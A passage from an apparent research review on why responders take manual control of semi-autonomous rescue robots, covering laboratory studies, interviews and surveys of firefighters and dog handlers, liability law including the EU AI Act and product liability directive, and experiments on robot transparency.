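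Participants took back control in these cases because the controller was pursuing a goal they had given up, not simply because they distrusted it. Many said they generally trusted the controller because it had sometimes switched at sensible moments, but they felt restricted and found it intrusive at times. Some thought it unnecessary, since switching by hand was easy.

A rescuer would probably face this problem more often than the volunteers did. They had to go to the middle of each room, where everything was visible. A rescuer searching for victims constantly makes small changes of plan, such as taking a second look under a car. The paper proposes but does not test controllers that predict the operator's new destination, check whether she is busy or tired, or negotiate with her before taking over.

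### Workload, time pressure and stress

In these experiments, driving by hand usually took more effort. Participants in Chiou's experiments gave it the highest scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A robot takes some attention even when somebody else is driving it. In the 2016 experiment, participants needed 33 seconds for a set of cards on its own and 39 to 42 seconds while responsible for a robot, whichever mode they used.

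In the abstract of their multi-robot search study, Gao and colleagues write that frequent drivers reported higher workload, but the groups differed only in time pressure, not in overall workload. It is unclear which caused which. Driving one robot while 23 others send pictures could make an operator feel rushed, or an operator who already feels rushed might take manual control.

The pattern of collisions suggests that many people let go of the joystick during the card task when they had the choice. If load alone drove people back to manual control, they should have held on to it. But they had been told to put the cards first, so the instructions may explain this as well as the load does.

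None of these experiments varied fear or stress independently of the task. A set of cards occupies the operator's mind but does not imitate smoke, an alarm or a person calling for help. To test the stress explanation, researchers would have to keep the robot and the course the same, raise the stress for half of the runs, and see whether operators took over sooner.

### How far students stand in for responders

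The participants in Chiou's experiments were mostly male students in their early twenties, and most played video games. Bartlett's participants were 23 on average, and 32 of the 40 were men. The participants could lose a gift voucher or some time, but nobody's life depended on them, and wrecking a simulated robot costs nothing.

These differences matter most for how often and how early people take over. Someone who is good with a game controller may be more confident in her own driving and so take over sooner. Knowledge of robots may have the opposite effect, as it seemed to in the study by Jiang and colleagues, so computer science students might wait longer than firefighters before taking over. The figures in the table don't show how often a responder is likely to take over.

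Comparisons within the same person are safer to generalize from students to firefighters. A firefighter's hands and eyes are as limited as a student's, so she too will probably drive worse while doing a second task, and object when software moves the robot away from something she is inspecting. It is less certain how soon she would take over from a robot that turns the wrong way, because waiting and driving badly would both have worse consequences for her.

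Testing in a simulator may be as misleading as testing on students. Chiou's mixed-initiative controller appeared to help in a simulated maze but not in a real building, although the software was the same and most of the volunteers had used it before. The building was clean, dry and well mapped, yet a hazard sign that was hard to read was enough to cause conflict between the operator and the controller.

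## What responders say in interviews, workshops and surveys

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students. Evidence of what rescuers think of autonomy comes from a small number of interviews, workshops and questionnaires, and from researchers who have worked beside rescuers at disasters.

### Robots that only answer yes or no

Robin Murphy's group took robots to the World Trade Center and La Conchita. About two years after the 2001 attack, she wrote that rescue workers refused to consider fully autonomous "yes/no" search devices, such as the hundreds of insect-sized robots that some proposed releasing into the rubble, all reporting to one operator. Rescue teams check every finding through a hierarchy of people, whether it comes from a dog or a camera. They can't check a bare "yes", and a mistaken "no" could send them away from a living person.

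Murphy did not report how many rescuers she asked or what she asked them, but *Up from the Rubble* draws on her group's extensive contact with rescuers at three disasters and in nine realistic field exercises. Its main results concern performance more than opinion. Two operators working together were nine times more likely to find a victim, and understanding the scene was a bigger obstacle to autonomy than navigation. The autonomy that rescuers refused was also not yet available. Murphy's group had found no autonomy software from competitions or military research that ran on robots tough enough for real rubble.

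She repeated the point after an apartment block in Florida collapsed in 2021, explaining in Robotics 24/7's *Champlain Towers Collapse Demonstrates Need for Disaster-Response Robots, Says Expert* that people want to see in real time while they look for victims and damage. They want robots that are easier to use, but not full autonomy at that stage, "if ever". One reason she gave is that developers do not know how to model what searchers are looking for. In an interview with Uncrewed Systems Technology (2025), she recalled that her group had first assumed all its robots would be autonomous, but learned from experience that people and robots have to work together.

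Murphy's observation about refusal mainly concerns who interprets the scene. A rescuer could reject a device that gives yes/no answers and still let a robot drive itself to a wrecked car, as long as she sees the pictures when it gets there. The observation therefore does not explain why the operators at Montelibretti took back control of the driving.

### Seven experts and 23 firefighters

The seven experts interviewed for NCCR Robotics, a Swiss research programme, worked for rescue agencies in the United States, Italy, Switzerland, Japan and the Netherlands. Nosengo reports that they wanted robots to be robust and easy to use, and that they wanted to keep a person in the loop because priorities can change quickly during a mission. They saw robots as tools to improve their own work and did not want autonomous replacements. They liked the three-dimensional maps research robots can make, but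 did not consider artificial intelligence reliable enough yet.

Jeff Delmerico, who led the NCCR review, adds that rescuers want a new tool to do something they cannot, or to do the same job better than a person. By that standard, a waypoint mode has to drive the robot better than the operator does. The experts also preferred single robots to centrally organised teams. A rescuer with one robot has less need to delegate than CSIRO's operators, who had several each.

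*Exploring the Ethical Landscape of Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue* (Harbers, de Greeff and colleagues, 2017) describes workshops with rescue workers in TRADR, a European research project. The aim was to find out which values matter to rescue workers when missions include robots, and where those values conflict. According to a review, *Ethical concerns in rescue robotics* (Battistuzzi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021), the three workshops involved 23 firefighters in total.

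Harbers and colleagues concluded that the people concerned are generally unable to judge what rescue robots can and cannot do. People who overestimate a robot may send it on an unsuitable task or hope in vain that it will save a victim, while those who underestimate it may leave it unused. Battistuzzi and colleagues present this conclusion as Harbers and colleagues' own view, so it is weak evidence of how firefighters misjudge robots. Measuring that would require asking firefighters what a particular robot can do and then testing the robot.

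The firefighters' concerns went beyond the robots' competence. They expected robots to replace people in the most dangerous and physically demanding missions. Harbers and colleagues feared that rescuers would then lose direct contact with victims, which could make it harder for medical staff to decide whom to treat first. They also saw a problem in deciding who is responsible when an unsupervised robot makes a mistake. Battistuzzi and colleagues cite another worry from a scenario study by Carlsen and others, that a robot's cameras would let outsiders watch rescuers closely and judge their work. Better driving or clearer explanations of the robot's actions would not win over a rescuer who dislikes robots for that reason.

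Few researchers had asked rescuers about these issues by 2021. Battistuzzi and colleagues searched five databases for papers that combined ethics with rescue or disaster robots and got 429 records. A first screening left 42, of which six met all the criteria. Only two of the six drew on workshops with potential users. Just one was about trust. In it, Stormont studied trust with a simulated fire like the one he built with Allan, so the paper contained no rescuers' opinions. The search exaggerates the gap, because it would have excluded a paper on why firefighters take over from robots unless the paper also discussed ethics.

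### A survey in eight countries

In *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 responders from China, Japan, Germany, Iraq, Italy, Greece, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group included firefighters, medical staff, commanders and technical operators. Half were under 35, three were women, and about three in ten had more than ten years of experience. The researchers translated the questionnaire from English into Italian, Greek and Chinese, and the responders filled it in online or on paper.

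In one part, participants completed a standard scale of attitudes to robots in general, rating statements such as "I can trust a robot" from 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree). Only one participant, a drone pilot, had more negative than positive personal feelings about robots. Three were more worried than hopeful about what robots will do to society.

Another part dealt with semantic information, which means information about what the things in a scene are and how they affect each other. Examples are that an object is a gas tank, or that an abandoned vehicle is blocking an ambulance. Participants answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5, shortened here:

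| Question | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| How well can you estimate the situation before a mission? | 3.3 |
| How often do you lose concentration, tire or become overloaded? | 2.8 |
| How useful is semantic information for building situation awareness? | 3.6 |
| How much do you use it during missions? | 3.5 |
| Can it help to predict or limit an unforeseen emergency? | 3.9 |
| Is it helpful if an AI agent "can process an understanding of the situation"? | 4.0 |

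A mean of 3.6 is only mildly favourable, since the midpoint is 3. More importantly, none of the six questions is about control. A responder could answer 5 to all of the last four and still want to drive the robot manually the whole way, because a label on a gas tank is useful whether a person or the robot is steering.

When asked separately what tires or overloads them, participants mentioned fear of error, time pressure, multi-tasking and losing control of the robot, among many other things. These answers suggest why some might want to keep manual control, although the researchers did not ask about that.

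Ruan and colleagues also asked participants how accurate semantic information would have to be for them to trust it and to find it useful. Among the 20 who gave figures, the answers averaged 74.6 per cent for trust and 67.8 per cent for usefulness, which suggests that many would use information they did not fully trust. Another participant would accept any accuracy as long as rescuers knew what it was, which amounts to asking for transparency.

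These percentages are hard to apply to a search. If two of 20 rooms contain a victim, a robot that reports every room as empty is right about 18 of them, or 90 per cent. It easily passes both thresholds but misses both victims. A rescuer who accepts 70 per cent accuracy for labels on a map has not necessarily accepted it for a device that reports only whether a room contains a victim.

Responders with more than ten years in the field tended to give higher ratings than the others on the last four questions in the table. This does not fit the idea that veterans resist new technology, but only about seven responders had that much experience.

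### Swiss firefighters and a drone with a hidden pilot

People who fill in a questionnaire mostly have to imagine the robot. Li, Katsiuba and colleagues instead brought drones to the regular exercises of two volunteer fire departments in Switzerland in autumn 2022 (*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones*, 2024). One exercise simulated a building fire and the other a forest fire. A large drone with a spotlight and a loudspeaker watched from above while a smaller one searched for victims. A hidden person controlled the drones, which seemed to fly themselves.

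The researchers interviewed 25 of the 67 firefighters and commanders who took part, usually for a little under 20 minutes. They asked about topics including the drones' performance and autonomy, and who should be accountable for the drones' actions.

The drones arrived 5 to 10 minutes before the crews, and firefighters said the spotlight helped them find people. Many still preferred a semi-autonomous drone, which would suggest options and leave the decision to a person. An exercise commander imagined a drone that had the brigade's maps of water points and could recommend a location for the commander to approve. Li and colleagues also cite earlier research on drone swarms in which firefighters wanted to set the level of autonomy themselves.

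Some reservations about full autonomy came from a fear of trusting it too much. One firefighter imagined colleagues saying that "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything" and then not searching again themselves. The imagined drone closely resembles Murphy's yes/no device, but the firefighter worried that people would believe its answer too readily. An operator might insist on control for the same reason, and recording that as distrust of the drone's flying would be wrong.

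Most of the firefighters had a limited understanding of what drones can and cannot do, and Li and colleagues think this made them less confident. The commander at the building fire said he would never take a drone on a mission without first practising with it ten times, as his crew does with its other equipment. Commanders also feared that drones would send them more information than they could handle, and one proposed adding a team member to filter it.

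The firefighters could not take control of the drones, so these interviews show what they wanted, not what they would have done. The hidden pilot probably also improved their opinion of the drones, because a person is less likely than software to hover for no obvious reason or search the same room twice. They might have liked real autonomous drones less.

### What dog handlers know about delegating

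Search-dog handlers already follow a partner whose decisions they cannot fully explain. Mott and Williams interviewed three handlers by phone or video call for *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*. All three were volunteers with wilderness teams in Colorado. The open-ended interviews covered training, trust, relations with commanders and new technology.

The handlers described something like variable autonomy. They let the dog lead for as long as possible and take over when something comes up that it cannot understand, such as lightning, a helicopter or a change in the team's plan. All three thought that handlers, especially new ones, second-guess their dogs too much. One, whom Mott and Williams call Paul, blamed a lack of trust in the dog for nine out of ten failed searches.

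That figure is a guess from memory and may be biased in the dog's favour. A handler who ignores a good dog and fails to find someone remembers it for years, but may soon forget rightly pulling a confused dog off a false trail.

Handlers learn to trust their dogs through tests in which neither they nor the tester knows where the missing person is hiding. They also study how scent behaves, so they can tell when to doubt a dog without understanding each turn it takes. On a hot, dry day, for example, scent rises and becomes hard for a dog to follow. Similarly, a robot operator who knows that smoke or shiny surfaces interfere with the sensors might be able to decide when to rely on the path planner without knowing why it chose a particular route.

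Dog handlers say that second-guessing a good dog is usually a mistake. A dog is far better than any person at following a scent, and certifying a dog and handler takes years. But a rescue robot may well be worse than its operator at getting through rubble, so second-guessing a poor path planner may be sensible.

Paul also described a search in which he trusted his dog and his commanders did not. At about two in the morning he told them he was 98 per cent confident that the dog was following the missing person up towards the continental divide, in the opposite direction to the one witnesses had reported. They did not believe him and ordered him back, also citing safety. The person had gone towards the divide, and died before anyone found them. A researcher who asked only handlers about trust would miss the commanders' refusal to believe Paul, which decided this search.

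Paul suspected that commanders would believe a robot more readily than a dog. He said he had seen drones impress people in demonstrations, but after about five disappointing searches the same people called them a waste and never wanted to use one again. Mott and Williams recommend hands-on exercises instead of demonstrations, with blind tests like those for dogs, so that searchers see a robot's limits before they depend on it.

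### Liking robots and letting them drive

Nearly all of the 22 responders in the survey felt more positive than negative about robots, yet all the operators at Montelibretti took back control. These results are compatible because the survey measured opinions about robots in general and the usefulness of one kind of information, while the operators in the tunnel had to decide whether to let a particular robot continue when it kept failing. Even someone who loves robots might well have taken control. The Dutch police officers who wanted "teleoperation first" also welcomed automatic help.

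Reports that responders are sceptical are also hard to compare. Chiou and colleagues, two of whom later worked on the survey, wrote in 2022 that people in emergency response are often sceptical about autonomous systems. Universiteit Leiden (2025), announcing a commentary on firefighting robots by van Manen, Smits and Fosch-Villaronga, said more broadly that many firefighters are sceptical of new technologies. Neither statement includes a count. A firefighter could, without contradiction, agree that robots are useful, doubt that they should act on their own, and be sceptical of new technologies in general.

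Recruitment methods probably make responders look keener on robots than they are. Ruan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks and acknowledge that their group was mostly "pro-robots". A responder who knows a robotics researcher is more likely than most to be interested in robots. Sceptics can ignore an invitation, and those who accept may be polite about the researchers' ideas. The dog handlers are also a selected group, because someone who never learned to trust a dog is unlikely to have remained a handler.

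Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem because the exercises were compulsory. But they interviewed only 18 of the 59 ordinary firefighters, because the exercises were in the evening and not everyone was available afterwards. Those who stayed to talk may have been more interested in the drones than those who went home.

Many of the people surveyed may also never operate a robot. A commander or paramedic can welcome what the robot finds without having to decide whether it or a person should drive. Robinson and colleagues studied that decision more directly by asking CSIRO's operators about missions they had just run, but those operators were developers.

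A survey could ask responders a more specific question than whether they trust robots, such as how many seconds they would wait before taking over from a robot that has stopped without explanation 10 metres from a car with someone inside. Some would probably give a longer time than they would actually wait in a smoke-filled tunnel.

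## Liability and the rules on human control

If a robot steers itself over a trapped person's hand, it may be unclear who is liable for the injury. That uncertainty could give a rescue service a reason to keep a person at the controls. In his master's thesis, *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications*, Wiltsche (2018) writes that liability or team leaders' lack of trust may prevent the use of rescue robots even when the technology works. He offers no evidence for this, and he is discussing whether to use robots at all, not whether to take over from them during a mission.

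### Who answers for an autonomous robot

Harbers and colleagues, who ran the TRADR workshops with firefighters, describe a responsibility-assignment problem. As Battistuzzi and colleagues summarise it, the problem can arise when an unsupervised robot malfunctions, makes a mistake or hurts someone. The operator, the software developer, the manufacturer or even the robot itself might be responsible. Responsibility is harder to assign if the robot learns, or makes choices that nobody explicitly programmed. Carlsen and colleagues add the previous owners of a robot that learns, since they may have shaped its behaviour. In a rescue, the commander who sent the robot in and the agency that bought it might also be responsible.

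In 2017 the European Parliament suggested in a resolution that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" with legal obligations. Critics replied that such a person would be too difficult to hold to account. The laws described below all place liability on people and organisations.

Manual control makes the question of liability simpler. The operator chose each movement, so an investigator can start with her and with whoever gave her instructions. This helps the investigator and the victim, but it makes the operator the obvious person to blame. If she is thinking only of herself, she may prefer to let the robot drive.

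An operator who formally supervises several robots may have to answer for a decision that she had no time to check. Even CSIRO's experts were slower to look at new finds when they were also directing robots.

An agency could also attract blame for refusing autonomy. If an autonomous robot would have reached a victim sooner, her family might ask why the fire service chose manual control. The family would need good evidence that the autonomous mode was better at that kind of site, which few agencies or manufacturers could supply today.

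### Legal protection for rescuers

Many legal systems protect professional and volunteer rescuers from liability if they act reasonably and in good faith, according to Battistuzzi and colleagues. The details vary and affect the operator and her employer differently.

Under Article 34 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, if someone exercising a public office breaches a duty to another person, the state or public body she serves is generally liable in her place. It can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A municipal firefighter who carelessly steers a robot into a victim would therefore seldom have to pay, but her municipality might. If liability discourages autonomy in Germany, it should affect robot buyers more than operators.

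California's protection also covers the employer. Under section 1799.107 of the state's Health and Safety Code, neither a public entity nor its emergency rescue personnel are liable for an injury caused by their actions in providing emergency services, unless they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The law presumes good faith and no gross negligence, so the injured person has to show otherwise.

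Neither provision distinguishes between manual and autonomous control, so an ordinary mistake would probably receive the same protection in both modes. A commander might lose that protection by sending a robot to drive itself among casualties against the manufacturer's warning, or by giving the joystick to someone with no training.

These laws limit who pays compensation, but an operator can still face an internal inquiry, bad publicity or, in serious cases, a criminal investigation. She may fear any of these more than a lawsuit, and she may not know what protection she has.

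The robot's recordings could make such an inquiry more likely, because outsiders could use them to judge a rescue in far more detail than they can now. Harbers and colleagues wanted information about victims and rescuers to stay within professional rescue organisations, which a court case could make impossible. Battistuzzi and colleagues suggest asking responders what they think about sharing the recordings. However, worry about the recordings is a poor explanation for manual driving, because a teleoperated robot has cameras too, and a log of joystick commands shows more about the operator's conduct than a log of the path planner's decisions. Someone who fears the recordings has more reason to avoid using the robot at all than to drive it manually.

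### Suing the manufacturer

A victim may also have a claim against the company that made the robot. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law and requires member states to adopt matching national rules by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed this from "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on the 9th under neither law. Robots sold earlier remain under the old law, so the change will reach fire services slowly, as they replace their equipment.

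Under the new directive, manufacturers are liable for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defective product. The victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product, so the developer of a faulty path planner can be liable alongside the robot's maker. A company that substantially modifies someone else's robot, for example by adding an autonomy module, and then sells it also counts as a manufacturer.

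Victims rarely understand a robot's software, and the directive partly allows for this. Once a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the robot's logs. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes full proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

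The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by arguing that somebody else, such as the robot's operator, also made a mistake. National law may let the manufacturer recover part of the money from that person afterwards. Even so, a victim who can collect everything from the manufacturer has less reason to pursue the operator.

The directive leaves out several things that matter in rescue work:

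- It creates no claim against a robot's user. The "economic operators" it makes liable are businesses in the supply chain, so national law still decides whether the person at the joystick, the commander or the fire service is liable.
- It does not cover damage to the defective robot itself or to property used only for professional purposes. A brigade whose robot drives off a ledge has to rely on its contract with the seller.
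- It does not apply to damage from nuclear accidents where international conventions that the member state has ratified already cover liability.
- It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a robot still answers for the robot.

Clear information about the robot's limits also matters legally, because courts consider a product's presentation and instructions, among other things, when deciding whether it is defective. If a manufacturer explains when its planner fails, users have less reason to expect it to work in those conditions. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to provide some of the transparency that Kruijff and colleagues want, although a warning deep in a manual may meet legal requirements without helping an operator working in smoke.

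### A survivor in a void marked empty

A hypothetical case shows how much the control mode matters. After a building collapses, a fire service sends a robot into a void under a staircase. The robot reports that the void is empty, so the commander moves her crew to another part of the site. Six hours later, rescuers find a woman dead in the void. The woman's family want to know who is responsible.

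In one version, the operator steers the robot, watches the video and overlooks a hand covered in dust. In the other, the robot explores by itself and its detection software marks the void as empty without anyone looking at the pictures. The family could make different accusations in the two versions:

| Accused | Operator steers and watches the video | Robot steers and software marks the void empty |
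|---|---|---|
| Operator | She overlooked a visible person | She failed to check the pictures, if that was her job |
| Commander | She moved the crew after one look through a poor camera | She relied on a bare "empty" |
| Fire service | It trained the operator badly, or answers for her mistake | It used the software against the instructions, or answers for its staff's mistakes |
| Manufacturer or developer | It sold a robot with a faulty camera or light | It sold detection software that was less safe than people could expect |

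Autonomy could give the family a stronger claim against the manufacturer, but the other possible defendants would stay the same. In Germany, the municipality would probably face the claim for its staff's mistakes with or without autonomy. In California, the family would have to show bad faith or gross negligence, which would be difficult if a trained operator had simply missed a dusty hand.

The claim against the manufacturer is uncertain as well. All detectors miss some people, so one miss does not prove that the software was defective. The family could point out that, under the European Union's directive, courts must consider any failure of a product to prevent damage if that is its purpose. A court would have to decide whether a search robot is such a product. The manufacturer might reply that its instructions told users never to treat a void as empty without looking at the pictures. If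 so, the family would turn back to the fire service.

Causation is a problem in both versions. The falling building injured the woman, and the robot only delayed her rescue. Her family would have to show that she would have lived if the crew had gone in when the robot first reached her. If her injuries would have killed her within minutes anyway, the mistaken report made no difference.

Now suppose that the robot drives itself to the staircase, but the operator checks the pictures before anyone marks the void as empty. If she overlooks the hand, her legal position is almost the same as if she had driven there herself, because she misread the scene and steering had little to do with the mistake. Fear of liability for a missed victim is therefore a much stronger reason to keep a person looking at the pictures, as Murphy's rescuers wanted, than to make that person steer.

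Who is driving matters for liability if the robot injures someone on the way. If its tracks crush a trapped hand, an inquiry would look at the operator's steering if the robot was under manual control, and at the planner and its safeguards if it was driving autonomously. That could justify manual control near casualties, but not everywhere.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act covers only some rescue systems and does not yet apply to them. The Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of artificial intelligence. According to EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, these include systems that classify emergency calls, dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, set priorities for dispatching them, or triage patients in emergency healthcare.

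The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, classifies a system as high-risk if it predicts how a wildfire will spread and clearly recommends where to send crews, even if staff make the final decision. It exempts a system that combines data from human responders, "autonomous rescue robots or drones" and other sensors to show an on-site commander where casualties are and what their body temperature is. This second system is not high-risk because it presents facts in a structured way and does not evaluate them for triage.

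The void under the staircase is harder to classify because "empty" is the software's interpretation of a picture, even though it looks like a fact. If the software also ranked the voids and recommended which one the crew should open first, it would look much more like a system for setting priorities. The examples do not make clear how to classify this case. The Commission published fuller guidance in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and does not seem to have issued a final version.

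Article 13 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must describe the system's abilities, its limits and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

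None of these duties requires teleoperation. An operator may satisfy Article 14 while the robot drives itself, if they watch it, understand what it is doing and can stop it. Steering the robot manually may provide no oversight of its detector if the operator accepts every "empty" result.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties, which will now apply to dispatch and triage systems from 2 December 2027. High-risk systems put on the market before that date generally must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A fire service that buys a dispatch system in 2026 may therefore use it for more than three years before the high-risk duties apply.

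Driving software could be high-risk for a different reason, as a safety component of a machine. The Omnibus narrows this category to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software meant only for automation or convenience. Software that stops a robot before it hits a casualty might qualify, but a route planner sold to save the operator effort might not. The Commission must write matching requirements, including those on human oversight, into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. It must also take the same requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components.

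Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* lists exceptions for when this is obvious and for internal assistants used by properly trained staff. The rule might matter if a robot used a chatbot to talk to a trapped person, but it would not require anyone to tell an operator why her robot had stopped. Under the Omnibus, organisations are also asked to support their staff's understanding of the AI systems they use, whereas they previously had to ensure it.

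### Pilots and line of sight

Drone rules come closer to prescribing who must be in control. In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers small civil drones, requires a remote pilot in command who can direct the aircraft. The pilot or a visual observer must normally be able to see the drone unaided, and one person may not fly several drones at once. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive these limits. Public agencies can also fly under a separate FAA authorisation. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules for routine flights beyond line of sight.

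The EU's Implementing Regulation 2019/947 requires the pilot to keep a drone in sight for most low-risk flights that need no authorisation. Flights beyond line of sight usually need an authorisation or a formal declaration. But the EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, excludes search-and-rescue and firefighting flights by or for a public authority, unless a member state chooses to include them. A municipal fire brigade must therefore first check its national law, while a private company filming the same site for an insurer must follow the EU rules.

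Under both the American and European line-of-sight rules, a drone can follow waypoints without constant steering while its pilot watches and remains ready to intervene. The limit of one drone per person restricts autonomy more, because it prevents one operator from supervising a team of drones, which is where autonomy helps most. These aviation rules do not apply to a tracked robot in a tunnel, so they cannot explain what happened at Montelibretti.

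### Does fear of liability change what operators do?

Operators can end up running a mission manually because of a legal rule or because they fear blame. If a rule requires line of sight, a pilot must keep the drone in view even if she trusts it completely and does not fear being sued. Wiltsche gives the military example of the Predator drone, which needed about 180 operators partly because legal constraints limited its autonomy. Changing such a rule could change practice quickly, but an operator who fears blame may keep driving by hand after the rule is gone. Reassurance from her employer may help her more than a new regulation.

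No court case seems to have decided who is liable when an autonomous rescue robot injures or misses a victim. No study seems to have measured whether fear of liability makes responders take control or makes agencies refuse autonomy. *Robotics and autonomous systems in public realm*, a review of human and social issues in emergency response, lists liability among the dilemmas that automation might bring. Zhou and colleagues name legal responsibilities as an obstacle for fleets of ground robots. Both concerns are reasonable, but neither paper counts how often liability changed a decision.

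The closest evidence concerns data sharing rather than robots. Battistuzzi and colleagues report an account of the 2005 terrorist attack in London in which emergency responders misunderstood the UK's Data Protection Act and failed to share information, which contributed to mistakes. If the account is right, a mistaken belief about the law can change what responders do in an emergency, even when the law permits the better choice. For robot operators, this shows only that such an effect is possible.

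The absence of court cases is hard to interpret. Rescue services have used few autonomous robots, so the robots have had few chances to injure anyone. Legal protection may discourage claims, and families may settle privately. Agencies that refuse autonomy on their lawyers' advice would also have no accidents involving autonomous robots for a court to consider.

An experiment could test how liability affects operators. Researchers could give responders the same robot and course, telling one group that their agency would bear all liability and another that they might be personally liable for the robot's mistakes. If the second group took over sooner, fear of liability would be a cause of reversion. A third group, told that they would be liable for mistakes under either manual or autonomous control, would show whether operators specifically feared liability for the robot's mistakes. To study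 the effect on agencies, researchers would have to examine purchasing records and legal advice, because the people who decided against autonomy may never have worked with the robot.

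## Experiments on transparency and explanation

Kruijff and colleagues argue that an operator who does not know what to expect of a robot will drive it by hand, however capable it is. To test this directly, researchers would give two groups the same robot, explain its behaviour to only one of them, and count how often each group took over. Most experiments on transparency instead measure how much people say they trust the robot.

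These experiments can measure stated trust (what operators report on a questionnaire), calibrated trust (how well their trust matches the robot's reliability), delegation (how much of the work they leave to the robot) and mission performance, such as the number of victims found. Only measuring delegation directly tests the claim about operators taking back manual control, because an operator can rate a robot highly and still drive it by hand.

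### What a transparent robot shows

Chen and colleagues (2014) sorted the information a robot can give its operator into three levels. In the doctoral thesis *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue*, Gabrecht (2016) used their model to design a display for a rescue robot.

Level 1 covers what the robot is doing now, including its goal, state and plan. Level 2 adds the reasons, such as obstacles that limit what it can do. Level 3 adds what the software predicts will happen, how uncertain that prediction is and where the robot may fail. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness.

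Suppose an operator sends a robot to a car, and pallets block its path. These invented messages show what each level would add, followed by a reason for failure and a request for help:

| Content | Message on the screen |
|---|---|
| Level 1: action and plan | Going to blue car. Stopped at pallets, 6 metres away. Planning a detour. |
| Level 2: reason | Gap between pallets is 55 cm. Robot needs 65 cm. |
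| Level 3: prediction and uncertainty | Detour along left wall takes 3 minutes. Chance of reaching car: 60 per cent. Smoke hides part of the wall. |
| Reason for failure | Detour failed. Barrel blocks left wall. No other route found. |
| Help needed | Take manual control and push right-hand pallet aside, or choose another place to view the car from. |

The operator learns from the first message that the software is still working. She can check the second against the camera image, which may show that the software has mistaken a loose plastic sheet for the edge of a pallet.

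The third message helps her decide whether to take over. Suppose driving to the car by hand takes 4 minutes, whether she starts now or after a failed detour. Letting the robot try takes 3 minutes, plus a 40 per cent chance that it fails and she needs another 4. That averages 4.6 minutes, so she should take over at once. If the robot had a 90 per cent chance of success, the average would be 3.4 minutes and she should let it continue. Accurate information can therefore give an operator a good reason to drive by hand.

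*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) defines transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. For example, a robot that stops at a gap may report "gap is 55 cm", but an operator who doesn't know the robot's width also needs "robot needs 65 cm" to understand why it stopped.

In the 2011 tunnel trial, NIFTi's robot could report whether an action was possible and when it started, but it often failed without adequately explaining why. The robot therefore gave its operators part of level 1 and too little of level 2.

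### Moving as firefighters do

An operator needs fewer messages if she can predict what the robot will do. This is one reason NIFTi's designers had their robot stop at the same kind of viewpoints that firefighters use. An operator who knows the firefighters' procedure will probably not mistake a stop beside a car window for a fault.

Kruijff and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. The tunnel trial did not compare firefighter-like movement with any other kind, so it cannot show whether the idea worked.

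The resemblance could also mislead an operator. Even if a robot stops where a firefighter would, its camera is close to the ground and it may not get over a pallet that a person could step across. If its familiar movements lead the operator to expect a firefighter's other abilities, the expectation gap could grow. Researchers could test this by pausing a video of the robot, asking firefighters where it will go next, and checking whether those who predict better also take manual control less often.

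### Explaining why a machine makes mistakes

Much of the case for explaining failures goes back to an experiment that did not involve robots. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated aid. After seeing the aid make mistakes, participants distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased both stated trust and reliance, even when the aid's performance did not justify either.

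The experiment shows that an explanation can change what people do as well as what they say. But relying on the aid here meant accepting its advice about a photograph, and the explanation did not help people tell a good aid from a bad one. A rescuer who learns that smoke confuses a robot's scanner might similarly blame smoke for every failure, even if the scanner also fails in clear air.

Gabrecht tested explanations with a rescue robot. Twenty-four people supervised a small robot as it searched a mock collapsed warehouse for victims, clothing and hazard signs. They had to report its mistakes while counting boxes on a second screen. They thought they were watching live video, but Gabrecht had recorded two seven-minute missions so that everybody would see the same events.

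In one mission, the robot gave short reports, such as "System got stuck – Recovery", and when it was likely to miss targets it reported only that target identification was "low". In the other, it explained that its right tyre was stuck in debris, or that it was likely to miss targets because of a problem such as poor light or heat affecting its sensors.

The explanations did not significantly change trust, workload or performance. Participants earned 53 per cent of the possible points with the explaining robot and 51 per cent with the other. Yet 15 of the 23 people whose interviews Gabrecht analysed preferred the explaining robot, and 5 preferred the other. Participants also rated the explaining robot as more competent and less prone to malfunction, although she had made both robots perform equally well.

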